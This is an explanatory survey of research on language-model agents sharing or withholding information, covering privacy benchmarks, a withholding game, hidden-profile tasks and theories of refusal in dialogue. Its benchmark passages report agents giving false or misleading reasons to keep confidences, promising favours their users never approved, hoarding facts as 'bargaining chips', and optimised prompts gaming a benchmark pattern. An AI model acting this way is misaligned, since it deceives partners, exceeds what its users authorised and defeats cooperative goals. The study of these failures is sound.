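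*PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can work together while keeping some information private. In each of 100 scenarios, two agents work for different owners, such as a software company and a supplier of AI services, and must together produce something like a schedule or a document. Each agent has its own records and a list of things it must not reveal. A language model scored the results, and the researchers checked a sample. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the pair met every requirement, averaged over four partners.

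| Agent that started | Task done, no secrets to keep | Task done, with secrets | Secrets kept | Task done and secrets kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.8 | 71.3 | 74.0 | 54.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.0 | 41.3 | 71.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.8 | 33.3 | 67.5 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 46.3 | 69.5 | 18.5 |

Secrecy lowered the average share of requirements met for all four models, but two of them completed the whole task slightly more often. Qwen both finished the task and kept its secrets 18.5% of the time (last column). If the two outcomes were unrelated, that rate would have been about 32%, so many of its successes probably came with a leak. GPT-5.1 shows no such pattern.

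Park and colleagues found three common failures. About three quarters of the worst leaks came in an agent's first three messages. In about 35% of sampled cases, agents were so vague that their partners kept asking for clarification. In 41% of sampled task failures, an agent made up a detail when it couldn't reveal the real one. Making up a detail is the worst of these for the partner, who may act on it. Saying "I can't tell you that" would at least have shown that something was missing. Telling the agents to reason step by step about privacy did not help.

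*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) used 200 negotiations among three to seven agents whose interests partly conflict. Even when told exactly what to keep private, GPT-5 revealed or hinted at 25.0% of it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.7%. The agents reached agreement in at most 13.5% of negotiations. But the benchmark guarantees a solution only if the agents know each other's private facts, so some tasks may have been impossible to complete without revealing some of them.

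*Loyal Agents* (2026) describes a small model trained to protect its user's interests against another party. The model usually completed the task without leaking private information, often by asking a question instead of refusing. Its leaks tended to come from explaining too much.

### Silence under questioning

Keeping a secret becomes harder when somebody asks for reasons. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), agents assign four employees to two tasks in a simulated workplace. Alice and Carol have each told colleagues in confidential messages that they avoid Bob because he harassed them, but one of them has to work with him. Their agents can read these messages, and the agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for "the actual obstacle". The agents are all supposed to fill the same schedule, but they serve different people, so this isn't strictly a cooperative game.

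As instructions to keep confidences became stronger, the share of agents that revealed the wish to avoid Bob fell from 71% to 29% and then to 1%. But the share that misled nobody also fell, from 38% to about 20%. With the middle instruction, 135 of the 140 agents built on open models tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those gave a false or misleading reason. Only 16 of 70 discussions produced a valid assignment.

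Some agents kept the secret honestly by declining to explain. This usually led to a deadlock because neither side would give way. Others checked their messages for names but missed what a reader could infer. For example, "The pairing on that ticket is a hard constraint for me" doesn't mention Bob, but everyone knew he was on that ticket.

### When the agent misjudges its partner's good

In the theory, a helpful assistant hides information because it shares the person's goal and knows which action best serves that goal. A real assistant may be wrong about the facts, the person's wishes or her ability to cope with the facts. She may not notice the error, because she would need the hidden fact to detect it. For example, if the assistant hides the only working version of CUDA because it wrongly believes that version is incompatible, she sees an empty list and gets no reward. If the assistant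 instead listed the version and marked it as doubtful, she could still try it.

In the manual example, the summary adds at most about 0.09 to the average payoff for any value of β, but it can lower the payoff by as much as 0.34. An assistant that isn't sure how error-prone the person is should therefore lean towards giving her the manual.

The agents in *Trilemma* show a different kind of misjudgement. Nobody told Alice's agent to avoid Bob. It correctly inferred from her messages that she wanted to, but it might then claim that she was well suited to work she was unprepared for. Of the 180 agents for Alice and Carol, 31 also offered favours that their employee had never approved. Taraz and colleagues point out that users would have little reason to look into any of this, because the outcome usually matches what they wanted.

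An assistant that has read thousands of pages has to leave most of them out, so a rule against all withholding would go too far. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let the user override it. A filtered list could include the note "four incompatible versions hidden" and a button to show them, which would keep nearly all the benefit of filtering and let the user correct a mistake. Similarly, a summary could link to the manual. Disclosure would defeat the disguised computer test, which works only if the user believes the display, so the assistant should ask the user instead.

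An override is a poor fit for information shared in confidence. If Ben could press a button to see why the road is closed, Ana's promise to keep the reason secret would be worthless. Only the person she made the promise to should decide whether to release her from it.

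## Why do language-model agents fail to share information that is free to share?

An assistant that hides incompatible software from its partner may be helping her. But language-model agents also withhold facts when nobody benefits, even after a partner has asked for them. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) study this with a game they built, in which sharing is free and every agent is instructed to cooperate.

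### Ten agents and a hundred facts

Ten agents, all copies of one model, work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, and each agent starts with a different set. Each agent has two open tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. Submitting a task earns $10,000, and a new task replaces it. A public directory lists who holds each piece. On its turn, an agent can request and send as many pieces as it likes, and it keeps a copy of everything it sends. The agents' instructions are to maximise the system's total revenue and to cooperate.

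The game credits each task's revenue to the agent that submits it, so sending a piece of information doesn't change the sender's own earnings. An agent that follows the instructions should always send, but one that cares only about its own earnings has no direct reason to send or refuse. The game is therefore cooperative only if the agents take the team's revenue as their payoff.

For comparison, Yadav and colleagues wrote a program that requests every missing piece, answers every request truthfully and submits each task as soon as it can. It completes 204 tasks on average, which they call perfect play, but this is the best result only for agents that wait for requests. If every agent sent all its information in the first round, each could then submit two tasks a turn, for a total of about 380.

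The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of perfect play. The last column shows truthful replies as a percentage of requests, and can exceed 100 because it includes pieces that agents sent without being asked.

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated | Requests answered in normal play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 108.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 87.7 |
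| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 65.9 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 77.0 |

o3 is more capable than o3-mini but completed only a third as many tasks. Across the eight models, all from 2025, general capability had almost no correlation with the score. Eight models are too few to show that the two are unrelated, but a stronger model clearly doesn't guarantee a better team.

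### Unwilling or overloaded?

A team can fail because its agents won't share information or because they ask and submit badly. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When requests are automated, the game sends the listed holders a request for every missing piece, so the agents only have to answer and submit. When replies are automated, the game sends a truthful reply to every request, so the agents only have to ask and submit.

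Gemini 2.5 Flash was bad at asking for information. It did well when requests were automatic, but no better than usual when only replies were automatic. o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini reached over 90% of perfect play with automatic replies but under 20% with automatic requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models withhold information, since they evidently know how to ask and submit.

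This conclusion fits o3 better than o3-mini. In normal play, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and its teams completed 103 tasks. With automated requests, the response rate fell to 76.5% and the teams completed only 35 tasks. The lower response rate can't explain such a large drop. Suppose each request has a 76.5% chance of an answer and the game repeats the unanswered ones every round. An agent that needs four pieces would then need about two rounds of requests instead of one, which would leave the team at about two thirds of perfect play.

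The volume of requests may explain much of the rest. When requests were automated, messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3. Multiplying by the number of completed tasks gives about 450 messages per game in normal play and 820 with automated requests, including roughly 220 and 350 truthful replies. So o3-mini's agents apparently sent more information while finishing a third as many tasks, though the margin of error is wide. They also submitted a smaller share of their ready tasks (61%, down from 95%), although submitting a ready task requires nothing from a partner. The game sends requests to all the listed holders every round, and an agent busy answering them may neglect its own tasks.

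Automating the replies doesn't rule this out, because it also means the agents don't have to answer anyone. A better test would automate both requests and submissions, or deliver the requests a few at a time.

Some models handled the volume of requests well, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answered over 93% of the automated requests and achieved over 90% of the performance of perfect play. Volume also does not explain o3's low response rate, since o3 answered about 60% of requests whether or not they were automated. If each of a task's four requests has a 60% chance of an answer, all four pieces of information arrive only 13% of the time.

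The response rates are uncertain. The same paper reports the 20-round results again in a comparison of shorter and longer games. The number of completed tasks is the same in both places, but o3-mini's response rate is 70.5% instead of 94.6%, and GPT-4.1-mini's is 15.8% instead of 77.0%. The number of completed tasks is more reliable, but it can't show why a team failed.

### Bargaining chips

o3's agents often wrote like traders. Each agent had to add "private thoughts" to its answer, explaining its strategy for the turn. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for signs of deliberate withholding, such as "withhold", "leverage" and "bargaining chip". They found them in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece "will be a great bargaining chip", while a Gemini agent planned to answer its partners first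 "to build goodwill".

Yadav and colleagues take this as evidence of deliberate strategy, though they acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may rationalise its choices instead of determining them. This is more of a concern because the answer format puts the list of actions before the thoughts, so an agent that follows it explains its choices after making them. Agents also reread their earlier thoughts every round, so one early remark about leverage could influence the rest of the game. The search is also crude, because it would count "I can leverage this data to finish my task" as a sign of withholding.

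Another of o3's thoughts suggests that it believed sending information meant losing it. The agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", but in this game a sender loses nothing. The prompt describes sending as a way to "transfer" information, which may have encouraged the mistake. An agent with this belief could hold back even if it cares about the team.

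The setting may also have encouraged the agents to haggle. They work for a company, exchange budgets and sales data, and see a board showing every agent's earnings in dollars, although Yadav and colleagues describe the environment as free of financial framing.

Only 0.1% of o3-mini's thoughts contained language about withholding, so they don't support the charge that it withholds information, although Yadav and colleagues put it in the same group as o3. The thoughts are more useful as a source of hypotheses. For example, if o3 withholds information because it expects to lose what it sends, stating in the prompt that senders keep a copy should help.

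### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes to the game. The first was an explicit protocol telling agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit as soon as they could. The second was a bonus of $1,000 for each piece of information an agent shared. The third hid from each agent the others' earnings, public system messages, and its own earlier thoughts. The table shows the change in completed tasks.

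| Model | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2% | +1% | +1% |

They argue that protocols help models that lack competence, while bonuses help models that are unwilling to share. o3 fits this account, since the bonus raised its total from 34 tasks to 100. But GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, which they also consider unwilling, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus.

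Even for o3, the bonus's effect doesn't prove that agents lacked motivation, because rewarding them for sharing pieces is also a strong hint that they should share them. o3's response rate rose only from 60% to 69%, while the share of ready tasks it submitted rose from 45% to 77%. If the bonus worked mainly by overcoming reluctance, the response rate should have risen more than the submission rate.

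The protocol looks like the best default for a designer because it raised the average for every model and requires no change to the payoffs. Hiding earnings had mixed effects, and because that intervention combined three changes, the effect of each change can't be determined from the results.

### When nobody knows which facts are private

The directory in this game shows each agent whom to ask. People in a meeting rarely have such a directory, and may not realise that their colleagues know different things. Psychologists study this problem with hidden profiles, which are group decisions where the shared facts favour a wrong option and the group can identify the right one only by pooling its members' private facts. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985).

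Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted it for language models. In one of their tasks, four agents choose between three places of safety. These are the main facts:

| Fact | Who knows it |
|---|---|
| A bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready with supplies | Everyone |
| A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers | Everyone |
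| North Hill has a usable school, but it lacks privacy | Everyone |
| A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, but a mudslide blocks the trails | Everyone |
| The river is just below the level of the bridge | Agent 1 |
| A dam upstream is about to release water | Agent 2 |
| A supply truck was heading for the tunnel | Agent 3 |
| A massive fire is blocking the supply truck | Agent 4 |

Based on the shared facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. But the first two agents' private facts together imply that the bridge will flood, and the other two agents' facts suggest a fire on the way to the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway.

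In each pair, neither private fact means much without the other. A high river is alarming only if more water is coming, and Agent 1 doesn't know about the dam, so it may leave out the river level even if its goal is to share everything important.

### Why groups settle early

A shared fact is more likely to come up than a private one because more agents can mention it. If each of the four agents has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact it knows, at least one of them will mention a given shared fact 76% of the time, but a private fact will come up only 30% of the time.

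Human groups show the same bias. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, summarise a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. The meta-analysis found that groups discussed substantially more shared than private information. Groups were also significantly less likely to find the right answer when the facts were divided among members than when every member had all of them.

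Early agreement also looks more convincing than it should. When all four agents begin by rejecting North Hill, each may take the others' opinions as confirmation, although they all rely on the same shared facts. Repeating those facts adds no new information, as with the repeated clues in Einstein Puzzles, but it can make the case for the wrong option seem stronger.

Agents that have doubts may not voice them. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, a 2026 paper on hidden profiles, records each agent's public recommendation and private answer separately, and its title states its main finding. If an agent publicly agrees while privately favouring another option, its partners have less reason to ask what it knows.

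### Divided facts in 65 tasks

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. They wrote three, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents, before any discussion, answered correctly at least 80% of the time when each had all the facts and at most 20% of the time when the facts were divided among them. This filter doesn't determine how well the agents answer after they talk.

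The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Group | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All the facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1, the same three tasks | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |
| Average of 15 models, 65 tasks | 8 to 22 (range) | 30.1 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7 | 67.1 | 98.1 |

Being good at the underlying problem didn't reliably help models pool information. On the three tasks that both people and GPT-4.1 attempted, GPT-4.1 did better than people when given all the facts but worse when it had to pool them. GPT-5-nano gained nothing from discussion, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower after discussion than when it had all the facts.

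More rounds of discussion didn't solve the problem. On the three tasks, GPT-4.1 got 23.3% right after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20. Accuracy generally fell as groups grew, from 51.4% with three agents to 2.3% with seven, though most group sizes had only five to seven tasks.

The agents didn't know that their information differed. Telling GPT-4.1 agents about the difference raised their score on the three tasks to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. That was still well below the 73.3% they scored when they had all the facts from the start.

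Li and colleagues then tried to find out whether the agents failed to disclose the facts or failed to use them. On 18 of the tasks, they compared ordinary discussion with three alternatives:

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One agent summarises the discussion every round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts and objections, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
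| Every agent's facts automatically added to its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that these models can use the facts once someone discloses them. So they fail mainly by not disclosing the facts, which can happen without any wish to withhold them.

In the "exchange" condition, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then review the strongest evidence and vote. The method is practical because nobody has to know in advance which facts are private. The improvement may be smaller elsewhere, because scores for ordinary discussion are oddly low in this test. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 17.3% here, compared with 55.0% on the full benchmark.

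Instructing one agent to disagree is a less reliable remedy. With this instruction, GPT-4.1's score on the three tasks rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%.

### Consilience

In August 2026, Babu and colleagues introduced a system in which a separate controller manages the discussion. After each message, every agent states a probability for each option. The controller uses these probabilities to measure how uncertain the group is and how much its members disagree. It also estimates how much new evidence the last message contained, how much it repeated and how long the discussion has become.

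One signal detects premature agreement. If p is the group's average probability for the leading option and G is the new evidence in the last message, on a scale from 0 to 1, the signal is

P = p × (1 − G),

but only early in the discussion, when p is above 0.70 and G is below 0.30. Suppose the group gives West City an 85% chance of being right after a message with G = 0.1. P is then 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.77, which suggests that the group is confident without having learned much.

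The controller can ask an agent to challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement, offer new evidence or contribute a useful fact. It sends challenges and questions about disagreements to the agent whose probabilities differ most from the group's. It sends requests for facts to the agent that has spoken least, since that agent is the most likely to have unshared information. In the evacuation, such a request could prompt Agent 1 to mention the river even though it doesn't know why the river matters.

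Babu and colleagues add a statistical check that limits how much worse the chosen request can be than the best one available. Requests are compared by the system's own score for the next step of the discussion, so the check doesn't guarantee a correct answer. It also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to try each possible request and generate the agents' responses.

Across 12 models on HiddenBench, agents averaged 83% correct with a controller that used simple fixed rules, compared with 26% when they took turns and 70% when they had all the facts but didn't discuss them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got every task right with the controller, up from 43.1% when the agents took turns. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, reached only 28.9%.

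The controller may not account for all of the improvement. Its prompts mark certain facts as "visible only to you" and encourage agents to share relevant evidence, and a similar hint had already helped GPT-4.1 in Li and colleagues' experiment. A fairer comparison would use the new prompts but let the agents take turns. Removing any one type of request from the controller lowered accuracy by less than five points on average. This would be expected if the prompts caused much of the improvement, but the remaining types of request could also have made up for the missing one.

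On a second benchmark, about planning group trips, the best controller raised accuracy from 49.8% to 66.8%. Agents that had all the facts but no discussion got 36.6%, so discussion seems to have helped agents both share information and use it.

### When finding the fact is costly

The agents discussed so far start with the facts their partners need, but an agent may instead have to work to find them out. Economists use the term *moral hazard in teams* for what happens when one member does work that nobody can easily observe and the whole team benefits. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns this problem into a game for language models.

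In the two-player version, each agent chooses one of several options with visible values, such as 13, 8, 6 and 2. One option is unsafe, and only the partner can find out which. If 13 is unsafe, the right choice is 8. Before choosing, each agent either earns 0.35 by answering an easy question of its own or spends 0.10 to look up its partner's unsafe option. An agent that looks it up can then post a warning. An agent earns 0.15 for choosing correctly, and each earns another 0.50 if both do.

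Suppose that agents pass on what they find, follow the warnings they get and choose wrongly without one. Ana's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Ben looks up Ana's danger | Ben answers his own question |
|---|---|---|
| Ana looks up Ben's danger | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| Ana answers her own question | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

Ana and Ben both do best when both look. But if Ben answers his own question instead, Ana loses by looking, so she should look only if she thinks he is more than 90% likely to look too. If they each received the average of their two payoffs, as in a cooperative game, each would get 0.55 when both look, 0.20 when only one does and 0.35 when neither does. Looking would then be much easier to justify, but Ana would still need to think Ben was more than 30% likely to look.

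### Not finding out, not telling and not using

A warning can fail to help because the agent never looked up the danger, didn't pass it on correctly, or had a partner who ignored the warning. The table gives percentages for some of the 18 models that Malenfant tested, each playing with a copy of itself.

| Model | Looked up the danger | Partner received a correct warning and chose correctly | Both chose correctly | Followed the answer format |
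|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 77.8 | 100 |
| OLMo3.1-32B | 59.0 | 52.7 | 27.3 | 96.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 26.7 | 2.2 | 0 | 48.9 |
| OLMo-7B | 76.9 | 11.2 | 1.2 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 74.8 |

Qwen3-0.6B hardly ever looked. Muse Spark 1.1 looked about half the time, and whenever it did, its partner received the warning and used it. OLMo-7B looked more often than Muse but rarely helped its partner, so most of its losses came after it looked. These columns don't distinguish whether OLMo-7B failed to give the warning or failed to use it. A researcher can separate the two failures by counting the correct warnings, or by giving the agent a correct warning and checking whether it follows it.

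Some of these failures are formatting errors unrelated to cooperation. The game counted any final answer in the wrong format as a choice of the unsafe option. Claude Fable 5 followed the format throughout in only about half its attempts, which lowered its score regardless of what it intended.

Not looking can also be the right decision. The team does better when both agents look than when neither does, as long as the cost of looking is below 0.30. Above 0.15, however, each agent earns more by leaving the looking to its partner. At a cost of 0.25, where looking helps the team but not the individual agent, GPT-5.6 Sol still looked about 80% of the time. At 0.40, where looking no longer helps the team, it looked only 4.4% of the time.

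### Whose payoff counts?

GPT-5.6 Sol behaved differently when Malenfant made the private payoff explicit. In this experiment, scripted partners always did their part, so looking up the danger always benefited the team. Malenfant varied α, the share of the team reward that went to the agent under test. For that agent, looking up the danger instead of answering its own question changed its payoff by

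α − 0.35 − k,

where k is the cost of looking. When this was slightly negative, Sol never looked, and when it was slightly positive, it always did. Claude Fable 5 looked in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. All three models answered every test question about the payoffs correctly, so they understood the cost. Fable's and Opus's explanations sometimes gave priority to keeping the partner from an unsafe choice.

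A model that takes its own payoff as the goal can therefore know that a fact would help the team and still not look for it. o3's response to the $1,000 bonus may have a similar explanation. Agents that are told to cooperate but shown their individual earnings have to decide which goal matters more. A designer can avoid this by scoring every agent only on the team's result.

But a team can do well without its agents sharing anything. When Malenfant automatically rewrote Muse Spark's prompts to raise its score, its success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate at which it looked up the danger fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the original game, the highest-valued option was always the unsafe one, so the new prompts had the agents pick the second-highest without asking anyone. Once Malenfant removed this pattern, the success rate fell to 12.5%, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was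 the unsafe one.

Malenfant then used a training method that varies the unsafe option while keeping everything the agents can see the same, and gives credit for looking only when looking improves the outcome. With the resulting prompts, Muse's agents looked up the unsafe option, shared what they found and used that information in every test game, wherever the unsafe option was.

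## What does a partner's refusal reveal?

Suppose Ben proposes taking the north road and Ana says no. She may have seen a roadblock or misheard him. A bare refusal, like any message that only names an action, leaves out the evidence behind it. Ben can still learn something from it if he knows when Ana tends to refuse.

### Four reasons to say no

Suppose Ben wants Ana to follow him up the north road in her own van. Her "no" could stand for any of these:

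| Reason | What Ana could have said | What it would tell Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The plan will fail | "There's a tree across the road" | Neither of them should go north |
| She can't do her part | "My van won't start" | He may still be able to go north alone |
| She prefers another plan | "We could pick up the parcels on the south road" | North may work, but south is better than he thought |
| She has misunderstood | "I'm not driving as far as the north bridge" | Nothing about the plan he meant |

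Because Ana and Ben share a payoff, a plan that is better for her is better for him too, so her preference is worth hearing.

Misunderstandings are harder to spot because the refusal may be correct for the plan as the partner interpreted it. This happened when two copies of Grok-3 wrote their maze coordinates in opposite orders.

### What Ben can infer from a bare "no"

In the original road game only Ben drives, and the north road is blocked with probability 0.3. Suppose Ana rejects his proposal to go north with probability 0.9 if the road is blocked and 0.2 if it is open. The chance of a block after a rejection is then

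(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66.

Going north is now worth only about 3.4 on average, so Ben should take the south road for 6.

He could do better by asking why. If Ana's answer settles whether the road is open, he goes north on the 34% of these days when it is open and south on the rest, which earns about 7.4. The answer is therefore worth about 1.4. If his question and her reply each reduce the payoff by c, asking is worthwhile when c is below about 0.68. If she had given the reason with her refusal, he wouldn't have needed to ask.

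The inference depends on how much more often Ana refuses when the road is blocked. If she refused equally often in both cases, Ben would learn nothing about the road from her "no", and going north would still be worth 7. He should change his mind only if the chance of a block rises above 40%, which requires Ana to be at least 1.56 times as likely to refuse on a blocked day as on an open one. If she refuses 90% of his proposals on blocked days and more than about 58% on open days, he should ignore her refusals.

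Ben also learns something when Ana doesn't refuse, because the chance that the road is blocked then falls to about 5%. Averaged over all days, he earns 8.06 if he acts on her response, compared with 7 if he ignores her and 8.8 if he always knows the state of the road. Bare refusals therefore provide about 59% of the possible gain, before subtracting the cost of any messages. If Ben also asks why after each refusal, his average rises to 8.62. The remaining loss comes from the 3% of days when the road is blocked and Ana doesn't object.

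### When a question gets no answer

An unanswered question is more ambiguous than a refusal, because Ben can't be sure that Ana received it. She may not know the answer, may have no way to reply, or may be unwilling to. None of these is necessarily evidence about whether the road is blocked. If her phone battery is equally likely to be flat on open and blocked days, Ben should still put the chance of a block at 0.3.

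But the reason for the silence may be connected to the answer. Suppose Ana fails to reply on 10% of open days but on 50% of blocked days, because she is often stuck in the queue at the roadblock, where there is no signal. Silence then raises the chance of a block to 68%, even though she didn't mean to tell Ben anything. Silence can also reveal what a partner is unwilling to say. If Ana has promised not to mention a police operation and goes quiet only when there is one, Ben can infer the operation from her silence.

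Sometimes a partner's circumstances rule out one explanation for a refusal. The public directory in Yadav and colleagues' game showed who held each fact, so when the o3 agents didn't reply, their partners could at least rule out ignorance.

A partner may also skip a question because the plan behind it won't work. *A Plan-Based Model for Response Generation in Collaborative Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Chu-Carroll and Carberry, 1994) gives the example of a student who wants to meet a seminar requirement and asks who is teaching the AI course. The adviser replies that AI isn't a seminar course and doesn't name the teacher. The student had implicitly proposed taking AI to meet the requirement, and once the adviser rejected that proposal, the question no longer mattered.

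### Shared plans

To treat a question as a proposal, an adviser needs some idea of the plan the two people are making together. Early programs for understanding dialogue usually assumed that one person had a plan and the other only had to work it out and help carry it out. Grosz and Sidner (1988), in *Plans for Discourse*, called this the "master-slave assumption" and argued that it doesn't fit conversation. Their counterexample was two children who build a tower together, one with blue blocks and the other with green. The children share one plan that includes actions by both, rather than each having a private plan for a tower with gaps where the other's blocks will go.

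Grosz and Sidner called this a *SharedPlan* and defined it by what the partners believe and intend. For two people to have a SharedPlan to lift a piano, they must both believe, and know that they both believe, that:

- each of them can lift one end;
- lifting both ends at the same time will lift the piano;
- each of them intends to lift an end as a way of lifting the piano.

To act together, two people must each really intend to do so, but they rarely say this in full. If one says "I want to lift the piano", the other can normally take it as a proposal to lift it together, and may accept just by asking which end to take. The other may also refuse explicitly, by saying "I can't help now", or implicitly, by saying "I hurt my back".

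The definition helps interpret refusals because a plan can fail at any of these points. A bad back removes the belief that both people can lift. If the piano were bolted to the floor, both could still lift, but their actions wouldn't have the intended result. A new helper would solve the first problem but not the second.

In another of Grosz and Sidner's examples, a user asks a computer system to mount a particular tape within five minutes. The system replies that it isn't allowed to mount that tape and that the user must talk to the operator, who is available after nine on weekdays. The user then asks about a second tape. A bare "no" would not have shown whether the problem was the tape, the deadline or mounting tapes at all. Because the reply identified the tape as the problem, the user could change the tape and keep the rest of the plan.

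The original theory covered only joint activities that break down directly into actions each done by one person, and it didn't properly explain why partners should care whether each other's actions succeed. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, revised it to fill these gaps and to allow for plans that are still incomplete. In their version, partners agree on at least part of a method, and each intends that the whole activity succeed and that the others succeed in their parts.

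In the main example, a couple named Kate and Dan are cooking dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes the lasagna, and they make the dessert together. Neither needs to know every detail of the other's dish, but they can't both use the same pan at once. If Kate asks for the pan and Dan refuses because he needs it, his refusal doesn't necessarily mean her recipe is wrong. Since he also wants her dish to succeed, he has a reason to tell her when the pan will be free.

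### Propose, evaluate, modify

A SharedPlan describes what partners have once they agree. Chu-Carroll and Carberry modelled how partners resolve disagreements, and built the model into a program that advises university students. One agent makes a proposal, and the other evaluates it against its own private beliefs. If the second agent rejects the proposal, it suggests a change. The first agent then evaluates that change as a new proposal, so the cycle can repeat many times.

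The 1994 version of the program checks a proposed plan for three faults: a step that wouldn't serve its purpose, a step that the person can't carry out, and a step that has a much better alternative. It starts with the overall goal and works down, because there is no point in improving one step of a plan that can't succeed.

To compare alternatives, Chu-Carroll and Carberry multiply the strength of each of the student's preferences by how well a course satisfies it, then add up the results. In their example, a student who very strongly prefers classes between 10 am and 5 pm proposes a course that meets at 8 am. That course scores 29 out of 48, while another that meets the same requirement scores 43. The program recommends the second course and gives the two features that contribute most to its score, its 2 pm start and its subject matter.

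A later paper, *Collaborative Response Generation in Planning Dialogues* (Chu-Carroll and Carberry, 1998), adds a third possible result of the evaluation, that the agent can't yet decide. The agent then works out what it would decide if it accepted all the student's doubtful evidence, and if it accepted none. If the decision is the same either way, it doesn't discuss the doubtful evidence. Otherwise, it asks for more information or states its own doubts. This rule follows the same principle as the value of communication.

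For example, a student says that Dr Lewis won't be teaching a course because he is going on sabbatical. The program has strong evidence against the sabbatical because its information is that Lewis doesn't have tenure, so it asks the student whether he lacks tenure. The student might reply that Lewis got tenure yesterday, or that he has special permission to go early. Either answer would remove the program's objection, but the first corrects its information about tenure and the second corrects what it inferred from that information. If the program had just rejected the claim, the student wouldn't have known which reply to give.

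### How people turn down a proposal

The model came from Chu-Carroll's study of 3,377 turns of real dialogue in which people booked flights, planned rail freight or chose a film. People rejected 133 proposals and went on to modify 128 of them, or 96%. The figure is high partly because the definition of modification was broad. A proposal counted as modified if the pair kept pursuing the same subgoal within the limits they had already discussed, as when a travel agent told a customer that one flight was sold out and suggested another. Still, the figure shows that people usually followed a refusal by working towards another plan.

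In one of the freight conversations, a person proposes loading oranges into a tanker car. The partner objects that oranges need a boxcar. The first person insists on a tanker, and the partner explains that the tanker is for orange juice, which they haven't made yet. The first person then says, "Oh we don't have the orange juice yet", and asks where the oranges are. The partner's first objection was correct, but the first person just contradicted it. The second worked because it revealed that they disagreed about whether the juice already existed.

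In another 29 cases, people were unsure whether to accept a proposal and looked for more information. They asked why in only seven of them. In 15, they mentioned the fact that made them doubtful and let the partner respond. For example, someone turned down the film *Crimson Tide* because it was supposed to be violent. The partner could reply, "Didn't you like Red October?" only because the refusal included that reason.

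In *The agreement process*, Di Eugenio, Jordan and colleagues (2000) studied agreement in 24 typed conversations. Each pair had to furnish two rooms and agree on every purchase. Each person had a private budget and a private list of furniture, but the two could pool their money. They earned points for things like matching colours and spending all their money.

In one exchange, a participant summarized their purchases, including two green chairs at $100 each. The partner replied that they should change the chairs, offered two red ones at the same price, and explained that green looked ugly with red. The participant learned from this reply which part of the plan to change and why. The partner did not object to the sofa or the table.

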